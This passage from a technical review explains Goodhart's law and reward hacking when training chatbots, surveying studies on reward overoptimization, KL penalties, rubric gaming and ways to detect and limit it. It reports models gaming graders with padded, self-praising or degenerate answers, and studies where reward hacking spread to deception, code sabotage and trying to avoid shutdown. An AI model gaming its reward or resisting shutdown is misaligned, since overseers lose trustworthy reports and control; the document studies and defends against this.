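Li and colleagues asked linguistics students, and Mustakova and Sorokin asked native speakers. Neither study tested whether learners understood the texts, and both had models rewrite existing sentences rather than hold a conversation. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2026) is closer to what a chatbot protocol would need, because it had university students of Japanese try chatbots meant for beginners. Prompting alone did not make the language easy enough, but methods that steer the model's word choice as it writes raised comprehensibility from 39.4% to 83.3% without reinforcement learning.

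That study also proposes measuring the share of words or word pieces in an utterance that the learner can't understand, and finds that this share tracks human judgements closely. It would be a natural choice of reward, although a chatbot could bring it to zero by answering every question with "yes".

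## Why a rising metric can stop serving its purpose

A chatbot can lower the reading grade of its answers by chopping sentences into fragments, without helping the reader. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How soon that happens and how much harm it does depend on why the measure differs from the goal.

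### Two small models

In the simplest case, a rating is the quality of a reply plus an error unrelated to quality. Suppose both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A chatbot writes 16 replies, and a program sends the one with the highest rating. On average, that reply has a rating of about 2.5 but a quality of only about 1.25, because half of its rating comes from error.

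The general formula appears in work at OpenAI by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When both averages are zero,

$$\text{expected quality} = \text{rating} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the fraction here is one half. Choosing from 1,000 replies instead of 16 raises the rating to 4.6 and the quality to 2.3. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the best of 16 has a rating of 3.9 and a quality of 0.8. A noisier rating therefore leads to higher scores and worse replies, but choosing by rating still works better than picking at random.

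In the second model, more of the measured thing helps at first and then does harm. Suppose a session with $q$ questions from the chatbot has a benefit of $10q - q^2$, and the rating is simply $q$:

| Questions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 16 | 0 | −24 |

The patient's benefit peaks at five questions. It falls to zero at ten, even though the rating doubles from five to ten questions. Beyond ten, the patient would be better off without the session.

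Checking correlations before training can easily miss the danger. If the chatbot currently asks one, two, three or four questions equally often, the correlation between the number of questions and benefit is 0.98. In the first model, the correlation between rating and quality is only 0.71. Anyone comparing the two ratings on existing sessions would trust the question count more, even though it is the one that can harm the patient when used for training.

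Random grader mistakes, like the ones Wang and Xiong measured, resemble the first model. In best-of-n sampling, replies that are overrated by chance are more likely to be selected. In reinforcement learning, random mistakes mostly average out over thousands of sessions because the policy can't learn to cause them. But if a mistake goes with particular wording, such as counting "Yes, I remember that" as a memory, the policy can learn to exploit it, and the error then depends on what the policy does.

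The question ratio, the user's share of the words, the reading grade and session length seem to fit the second model better. Each has a sensible range but can keep rising (or, for the reading grade, falling) beyond it. The true curves are unknown and can't be derived from the I-CONECT trial.

Gao and colleagues use a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Under it, the first model's effect is regressional and the second's is extremal. The other two kinds are causal and adversarial. In the causal kind, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. People with better memories may talk more, for example, but getting someone to talk more needn't improve their memory. A randomised trial can settle whether it does, but no amount of transcript data can. In the adversarial kind, the policy manipulates the measurement. Gao and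 colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

### Gaps that no rule can quite close

Developers would like a rating that training can raise indefinitely without doing harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what such a rating would have to be like. They call a rating hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the rating and the other is better for the goal. This is a demanding standard, as three invented chatbots show:

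| Chatbot | Average rating | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.8 | 5 |
| Good | 1 | 10 |

The rating puts all three in the right order. But a language model's behaviour varies, so a fourth chatbot could act like the good one in 70% of sessions and like the poor one in the rest. Its average rating would be 0.7 and its average benefit would be 7. Replacing it with the middling chatbot would raise the average rating to 0.8 but lower the average benefit to 5.

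Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies' probabilities can vary freely, which is roughly true of language models, there is always some change of policy that raises the rating but serves the goal less well. The only exceptions are a rating that ranks every policy exactly as the goal does and one that gives every policy the same score. The result holds even among policies that already score well.

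The result is different for a finite list of policies, such as five finished chatbots, where a safe and useful rating always exists, even if it doesn't match the goal exactly. However, the proof doesn't show that the rating a company uses is both safe and useful.

One of their examples gives a rough guide to what a protocol can leave out. A robot can clean three rooms, all equally valuable to the owner. If it is rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a higher reward never means a worse result. If it is rewarded only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning just that room than by cleaning the other two, which the owner would prefer. In this example, leaving rooms out of the reward is harmless as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room included. By that standard, a therapy protocol can omit a rule about greetings but needs one about suicidal patients.

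Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a rating as hackable even if training would never reach the two policies that make it so. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust claims that a rating is safe by design, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a particular rating will do.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) comes closer to predicting harm. In its model, a person wants more of several things but has to trade them off because resources are limited. A machine maximises an objective that includes only some of these things. If the machine settles on a final state, everything left out of the objective has fallen to its lowest possible level.

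Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the lowest possible score is 0 and the site starts out strong on the two things it doesn't reward:

| Stage | Each rewarded score | Each omitted score | Total rewarded | Overall total |
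|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective helps up to the best point. Between the last two stages, the rewarded scores rise by 0.1 while the others fall by 2.

The loss is modest because the omitted scores can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the overall result can be arbitrarily bad if the omitted scores can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't make up for unlimited losses. The second condition is plausible when resources are limited.

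A half-hour conversation is limited too, since every turn the chatbot uses for questions leaves less room for anything else. Jeong and colleagues saw coherence collapse when they left it out of their reward for simplified text. But omitted qualities don't always compete with rewarded ones. The therapy chatbot in TherapyGym improved at two skills that its reward left out, probably because they overlap with the rewarded skills. The model applies once all such overlaps have been used up, and training may stop well before that.

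### How far training can go

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a policy for a smaller model's score and tracked the gold-standard model's score.

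The gold score first rose and then fell. They describe its change with two formulas, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so it measures how far optimisation has gone. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

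| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $\alpha / \beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

The best-of-n formula has the same form as the second small model, which used questions instead of distance and had $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from eight gives 80% of that peak gain. This is a good argument for stopping early, since getting the last 20% requires going right up to the point where further selection starts to do harm.

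The best-of-n formula, fitted to results with up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable at very small distances. Larger reward models and more data made overoptimisation milder, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

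Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of training data to this picture. For a simplified setting in which the quality of responses varies normally, they prove that

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. For the best of 16, $K$ is 1.84, so the gain can't exceed 1.92 standard deviations whatever the data. A perfect rating would achieve 1.77, and the noisy one in the first small model achieves 1.25.

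They tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, with the number of comparisons, $M$, ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with the square root of $\log M$, which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest reward models, a curve based on $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth is very slow either way. The theory also suggests letting the KL divergence, $K$, grow in step with $\log M$, so 500 times as much data would justify only about twice the divergence. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and didn't train a policy.

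These results apply most directly to a reward model that has learned compliance ratings. If code computes the rating, there is no prediction for more data to improve. The remaining danger is the difference between the rating and the intended behaviour. Gao and colleagues left the corresponding difference out of their experiments, because they treated the gold model's judgement as the truth. A developer therefore can't use their curves to work out how many questions are too many.

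### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

Developers usually rely on a KL penalty to keep the policy from moving past the point where the gold score peaks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, since the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. They caution that this may depend on the training settings.

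A KL penalty may also fail to limit the damage if a rating occasionally produces enormous scores. Suppose that once in ten million replies, the starting model writes a text that a faulty rating scores at a million, and training raises the rate to one in 10,000. The average reward rises by about 100, while the quality of the other 9,999 replies in every 10,000 doesn't change. The KL divergence is only about 0.0006, so the penalty is tiny.

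Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, yet be no more useful than that model. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself is light-tailed but has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty improves quality without limit.

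The practical risk seems low for ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Also, the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training may never find them.

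The problem is easy to spot in rule-based ratings because it depends on whether the formula has an upper limit. The word ratio has none, unlike the question and recall ratios, so a chatbot that says one word to a user's 300 scores 300. The measure of textual lexical diversity is worse, giving 2,800 to a list of 100 words in which only the last repeats the first, compared with 60 for the earlier 390-word example. If no word repeats, the formula divides by zero. Using the user's share of all words or capping the score removes this danger, but neither helps with the second small model, where ten questions are harmful even though ten isn't extreme.

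More commonly, a rating works for the starting policy and fails elsewhere. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this case in *Correlated Proxies*. The rating must correlate with the goal in the starting policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs if optimising the rating produces a policy that does worse on the goal than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and it is also closer to what a developer wants to know.

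In one test case, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of simulated traffic. Higher average speed normally means shorter journeys. But when the cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the slip roads, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars trying to join waited. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so the designers could not have foreseen this from ordinary data.

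Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in the goal:

$$\text{gain in goal} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in rating} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Both gains are in standard deviations of the starting policy's results, and $r$ is the correlation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far behaviour has moved. It is the ratio of each behaviour's new probability to its old one, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1.

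Before training, the question-asking chatbot is equally likely to ask one, two, three or four questions. Training makes it always ask four, which raises the rating by 1.34 standard deviations. Asking four questions is now four times as likely, so $\chi^2$ is 3. With $r$ at 0.98, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 1.05 standard deviations, or about 6.0 points of benefit. The true gain is 6.5 points, from 17.5 to 24. If training instead makes the chatbot ask ten questions, which it never did before, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the formula no longer guarantees any gain.

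A chi-squared penalty also increases much more than a KL penalty when a rare behaviour becomes more common. For the policy that writes the million-point text once in 10,000 replies, $\chi^2$ is about 0.1, more than 150 times the KL divergence.

The table shows the true reward, where higher is better, in two of their experiments. In the first, a program controlled insulin doses for simulated patients, and the rating it received gave too much weight to cost. In the second, a language model was trained on a small reward model's scores, and a larger reward model's scores served as the true reward.

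| Training | Blood glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on each action | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on each action | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | – |

For the language model, both penalties prevented a large loss and allowed a small gain, and the difference between them is too small to mean much. The glucose results are more worrying for anyone training on whole conversations. A penalty on each action kept each dose close to normal, but the small changes added up and pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Only a penalty that also covered the situations those actions led to produced a real improvement. A chatbot could likewise stay close to its usual wording in every turn and still lead a patient into a conversation the starting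 model would never have had.

### Fixed rules and learned reward models

A reward model that has learned to predict a rule's ratings keeps the rule's gaps and adds prediction errors of its own.

The comparison is less one-sided if the reward model was trained on people's preferences. It may pick up qualities that nobody wrote down, such as tact, so its gaps may be smaller. But its errors are harder to find because nobody can read the model like a formula. A developer who looks at the word ratio can work out in a minute that saying nothing scores well.

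Prediction errors also tend to grow during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, observed this while training models to compare two answers and explain the choice. Part of the reward was how well the explanation matched a human expert's. Human explanations were scarce, so a separate reward model learned to predict that part. Its accuracy gradually declined as the policy's writing changed when they froze it, but it stayed accurate when they kept updating it on new output.

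The benefit for the finished models was small. One model averaged 55.5% accuracy on seven tests with updates and 54.9% without them. Another averaged 63.6% with updates and 62.7% without. More aggressive updating lowered the first model's average to 54.1%.

A fixed rule needs no such updates, but its scores can become less closely related to quality, as ROUGE's did, and rerunning it won't show this.

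### Shortcuts in recent training

Programs can check many instructions exactly, such as "use this word three times". In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new checkable instructions. They found that most models had adapted too closely to the small set of instructions in existing tests and did poorly on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning with programs as the reward improved performance on new instructions, but the trained models tended to put the checkable instruction ahead of the rest of the request. A chatbot trained on a vocabulary list and a word limit could likewise put those rules ahead of what the user asked for.

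The failures are easier to see when a language model does the grading. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A grader of the same size compared each prediction with what the person actually said. It gave one score for similarity of meaning and another for including all the information, for a maximum total of 2. These two criteria were the sensible choice because graders had agreed with people much more on them than on style or intention.

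Two annotators then compared 100 predictions from each model with the real replies, without knowing which was which:

| Training | Grader's reward at the end | Share preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Grader's score | about 1.4 | 0% |
| Grader's score, with reasoning before the reply | about 1.8 | 0% |
| Imitating real replies | – | 47.25% |
| Imitating real replies, with reasoning before the reply | – | 49.75% |

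The reward rose throughout training, but the trained models lost every comparison. They wrote very long replies, repeated earlier turns, reaffirmed what the other person had said, asked needless questions and put several possible answers in brackets. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these behaviors but introduced new ones. Reasoning before replying worsened the models' gaming of the reward when the grader set it, but helped when the model learned from real replies.

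A larger grader, Claude Opus 4.5, was harder to fool, but the team tested it only on shortcuts that had developed against the small one. Training directly against the larger grader might have produced different shortcuts. A simulated patient trained this way would be wordy and over-agreeable, and would make a chatbot's word ratio look better than it is.

Wang and colleagues ran into similar problems. They first rewarded recall, the share of the human expert's points that the model also made. The model learned to list far too many points because recall doesn't penalize extra ones. They switched to F1, which also accounts for the share of the model's points that were correct. Late in training, the model began repeating the same point, its explanations became very long, and it chose the better answer less often. The team then told the grader to check for repetition first.

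They had added this reward because a model could also easily satisfy the simpler one for the wrong reasons. With only two answers to choose from, a model can guess. Even strong models gave a flawed explanation in roughly a quarter to a third of the cases where they picked the right answer. Any yes-or-no rating has this weakness, since a chatbot can get the right result without the behaviour the rating is meant to measure.

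Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a role-play model in *CPO* and penalized long replies from the start because they expected the model to game its ratings. They also had the grader score replies in groups instead of one at a time, which made its scores agree better with people's. The resulting model beat one trained the ordinary way in automatic and human comparisons, but by less when people judged. People agreed only moderately with one another, which may explain part of the difference. In a task this subjective, it is hard to tell whether a higher rating comes from gaming or from a difference in taste.

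### Whether gaming spreads to other conduct

Two studies from 2025 suggest that a model that learns to game its rewards on one task may also start to behave badly outside that task.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected over a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple program that satisfied the scoring method but not the method's purpose. They fine-tuned several models on these examples, and the models then gamed new tasks too. GPT-4.1 also showed unrelated bad behavior, such as giving dangerous advice and trying to avoid being shut down.

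In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on the tests that set its reward, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but some of the bad behavior remained when it worked as an agent.

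Gaming was more likely in both studies than it would normally be, because Taylor and colleagues trained on ready-made examples of cheating, and Anthropic chose tasks with loopholes and told its model about them. The studies show that gaming can spread, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

Anthropic also found that the wider misconduct largely disappeared when the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, even though the model still cheated. One explanation is that the misconduct comes from learning to do something the model has reason to regard as forbidden. If so, these experiments are a poor match for a chatbot that drifts into asking too many questions, because no instruction told it to stop at five. They are a closer match for a chatbot that learns to praise its own advice so that the grader marks it as relevant.

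## Checking the trained model and limiting the damage

A high compliance rating is weak evidence that a chatbot is fit for use, because training raises the rating whether or not the conversations get better. Whoever approves the chatbot needs evidence that doesn't come from the reward. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, so that clinicians don't spend time on a chatbot that fails one of them.

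### Reading and editing the top-scoring answers

If the model has learned a shortcut, the shortcut will probably be most common in the highest-scoring answers. Someone should read a few dozen of these from late in training alongside some from the start. The same phrase, layout or habit in replies to quite different people is a bad sign. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on medical rules wrote answers four times as long as it had before this training. In one emergency, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before telling the user to call 911.

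Comparing answers from early and late in training matters because each may look fine by itself. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted faults in a grader to see when a model would find them. In one set-up, the grader gave a bonus to any answer that praised itself. The model learned to exploit the fault in six of eight set-ups. It began adding blessings to medical answers at step 68, the earliest case, but didn't begin praising itself in answers to general instructions until step 478, the latest, so a short trial run can miss the problem. The model picked up habits sooner when they already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because training reinforced the habit along with the good answer.

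A language model can help read the trained model's answers. An agent that compared answers across training steps, without being told what the fault was, detected all six cases. It identified when the problem began to within 16 steps in five cases and was off by 82 steps in the sixth. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three cases. However, each grader had only one planted fault, and a real grader may have several that overlap.

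The next check is to edit answers in ways that clearly do or don't improve them, and see whether the score changes accordingly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with answers to 300 clinical cases. Under an ordinary weighted sum of criteria, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the effect of rewording the answer. Recommending an unjustified high-risk test made almost no difference. Replacing an answer's key advice with a technical term could therefore raise its score. The answers came from the untrained model, so this check can expose a bad reward before training begins.

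For a chatbot like A-CONECT, testers could add "Isn't that nice?" to every turn, replace the user's stories with "Yes, I remember", or delete the reply to a suicidal remark. None of these edits should raise the reward, and the last should lower it sharply.

### Measures and judges from outside the reward

Developers should also track some measures that are not part of the reward. It is a bad sign if these get worse while the reward improves. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model's score on criteria of the kind used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on a separate set of criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians had written the separate set to test whether an answer got the main decision right.

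Rules that code can check exactly have the same problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained small models using only a program's compliance check as the reward. On IFBench, which adds checkable instructions to ordinary requests, average compliance rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of how well the answers dealt with the request itself fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

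Much larger models show a similar weakness. When a request came with an instruction to include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and got full marks for compliance. Judges gave that reply 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.3 for the model's answer to the same request without the instruction.

A stronger judge that took no part in training can catch other problems. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini as the grader in training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the same answers. On difficult medical questions, the cheaper grader's score kept rising and reached 72%. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. It is a warning sign when one judge's score falls while the other's rises, but a gap alone may only mean that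 one judge is stricter.

The outside judge should also assess some answers without seeing the rules. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, three leading models compared a trained medical model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rules, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the weight in the rules rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content, so a longer answer had more ways to gain points than to lose them.

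One outside judge isn't enough to check the trained model. On science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model about 1% of the time, while another preferred it 90% of the time. When judges disagree that much, a person has to read the answers.

### Blinded experts and real outcomes

If the chatbot passes these checks, experts should rate whole sessions from before and after training, shuffled and unlabeled, as the clinicians did for TherapyGym. It is a bad sign if they find less improvement, or more safety violations, than the grader did. It is also a bad sign if their overall impression gets worse while the scores for individual rules improve. This is easier to spot if they give their overall impression before they see the rules.

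Some sessions need two raters. Huang and colleagues report that the original study of the therapy scale they used found an inter-rater reliability of only 0.59, even with human therapists.

A small sample can show a large change in average quality, but it says little about rare failures. If a chatbot mishandles a share $p$ of crises, the chance that a sample of $n$ crisis sessions contains no failure is

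$$(1-p)^n$$

With 20 sessions, the chance of seeing no failures is still 5% when $p$ is 14%, so a clean result is consistent with a chatbot that fails one person in seven. It takes about 300 clean sessions to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ordinary conversations won't include that many crises, so testers have to write them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests in addition to human judgements.

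The final check is to measure the outcome the protocol is meant to improve, such as memory in I-CONECT or symptoms in therapy. This requires a randomly assigned comparison group, because people may improve or decline for other reasons. If compliance is high but the outcome is no better than in the comparison group, either the rules miss what matters or the chatbot follows them only superficially. Such a trial can take months, and it loses much of its value if the outcome was part of the reward.

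### Caps, bands and targets

The easiest safeguard to add is a cap, which stops a score from counting above a chosen value. Capping the word ratio at 0.7 and the question ratio at 0.6 changes the result for the three sessions scored earlier with the weighted sum. Session A had the A-CONECT chatbot's scores, session B had those of ChatGPT without instructions, and session C was invented to have many questions but few memories.

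| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 0.545 | 0.306 | 0.640 |
| Word ratio capped at 0.7, question ratio at 0.6 | 0.542 | 0.306 | 0.430 |
| Same caps, but the grader wrongly counts 30% of C's turns as memories | 0.542 | 0.306 | 0.580 |
| Word ratio capped at 2.33, question ratio at 0.6 | 0.542 | 0.306 | 0.580 |

With the caps, A scores higher than C again, because C's extra questions and its user's extra words no longer count. But recall is now the only score that can still raise the reward for A or C, so further training concentrates on the least reliable grader. If C's chatbot keeps asking "Do you remember?" and the grader counts "Yes" as a memory, C can overtake A again. An error rate of 30% is quite possible, since GPT-4 mislabelled 37% of turns when Hong and colleagues checked it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that for about 18% of wrongly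 credited criteria, the grader had inferred a claim that the answer never made.

The last row shows how much the result depends on the cap. The I-CONECT protocol specifies a word ratio of at least 2.33, and with the cap at 2.33, C wins even if the grader makes no errors. A cap of 0.7 is right only if clinicians agree that A is the better session.

A cap also scores a question in every turn as highly as one in 60% of turns, so discouraging excess requires something like a target band. With the word ratio capped at 0.7, giving no reward for a question ratio outside 0.4 to 0.7 would lower C's reward to 0.310 and leave A's at 0.542.

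Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for such limits by experiment. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched the real one, and the other whether it had the same intent. As training raised either reward alone, a separate quality score rose and then fell. The team called the reward's value at that peak its proxy point and used it as a target. Their best method was

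$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar r_i = \theta_i \ \text{ for each reward } i$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average of reward $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its target. In other words, the policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while hitting every target. The program raises a reward's weight while its average is below the target and lowers it, if necessary below zero, once the average is too high.

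This worked better than a fixed weighted sum and held up better when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, and the best target for one reward changed when the other was present. Finding the targets therefore requires measuring real quality repeatedly, which for a clinical chatbot means collecting expert ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of other automatic scores instead.

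They also pointed out that the mathematics guarantees only that the average of the policies converges during training, not that the final policy does. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for training with one main objective and minimum scores for the others. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the 2023 method to a single learned reward model.

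A model can meet a target for an average without doing well in any single session. In the invented example where $q$ questions bring a benefit of $10q - q^2$, five questions are best. A chatbot that asked ten questions in half its sessions and none in the rest would average exactly five, but every session would have zero benefit. Setting a limit for each session prevents this.

Yoon and colleagues put a band on each answer instead of each rule. They started from a formula for the probability of a response $y$, given a request $x$ and extra instructions $c$:

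$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

A program that checks the instructions covers only the first term. The second measures how natural the response would be as an answer to the request alone, and nothing in the reward protects it. Rewarding that term directly made the models repeat predictable phrases, so the team set limits on it. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability of the response's tokens under the starting model, given only the request. The lower limit $\ell_0$ is the value of $\ell$ for the starting model's own answer to the request with the instructions, and the upper limit $\ell_1$ is the value for its answer without them. If $v$ is the share of instructions that the response follows, the reward is

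$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response that follows two of three instructions earns 0.67 below the band, 0.77 inside it and nothing above it.

| Training | Compliance (out of 100) | Quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| Program's verdict only | 44.9 | 3.0 |
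| Program's verdict with a band | 34.6 | 4.6 |

The band protected quality but eliminated more than half of the gain in compliance. It needs one more calculation per response and no extra model. The method also assumes that the starting model already answers the request well, which is a poor assumption for a therapy chatbot whose ordinary answers the developers want to change.

### Hard constraints instead of weighted sums

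If the score is a weighted sum, a chatbot can make up for missing the criterion that matters most by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups the criteria into two to five dimensions, such as ruling out an emergency, and gives credit for a dimension only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

Suppose a dimension has three independent criteria, and the chatbot gets credit only when it meets all three. If it meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time, it gets credit 8.1% of the time. Raising the hard criterion to 20% doubles this to 16.2%, while raising an easy one to 100% increases it only to 9%. If the criteria were simply added together, either improvement would raise the score by the same amount.

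Each dimension also has a failure clause, which cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. With this reward, an answer lost 5.8 points for recommending a needless high-risk test and gained only 2.2 for naming an item without discussing it. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria after training with this reward, compared with 26.0 after training with the weighted sum. For a model twice the size, the scores were 45.8 and 29.5. Shortening the answers by 42% had almost no effect, so length wasn't the main cause of the damage.

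Even so, 36.8 is well below the untrained model's 54.1. In the same paper, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, without reinforcement learning, produced a higher score than the untrained model's on these criteria, but accuracy on a medical exam fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. A developer who has good example sessions should try this kind of fine-tuning before training with any reward.

A veto is stricter still. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by 1 if the response follows every rule against gaming and by 0 if it breaks one:

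$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \times \prod_{j} s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the response follows rule $j$ and 0 otherwise. No number of polite questions can then make up for ignoring a suicidal patient. But with a veto, a single false alarm from the grader removes the entire reward for a good session, so a veto suits a few serious rules with a well-tested grader.

### Knowing when to stop

Stopping training early is simple and often works well. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the model from around step 240 was better than the one from step 600. The training score was still rising at the end of the run, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

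*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rules in its instructions. A program then compares how probable those answers are for the same model with and without the rules:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request, rules})\right]$$

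Each log-probability is an average per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and rises towards zero as the model learns to follow the rules without seeing them. When it stops rising, training has probably stopped helping. In four runs, $\Delta$ correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with an outside panel of judges' scores, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. $\Delta$ can't detect a gap in the rules themselves, because it compares the model with its own rule-following answers.

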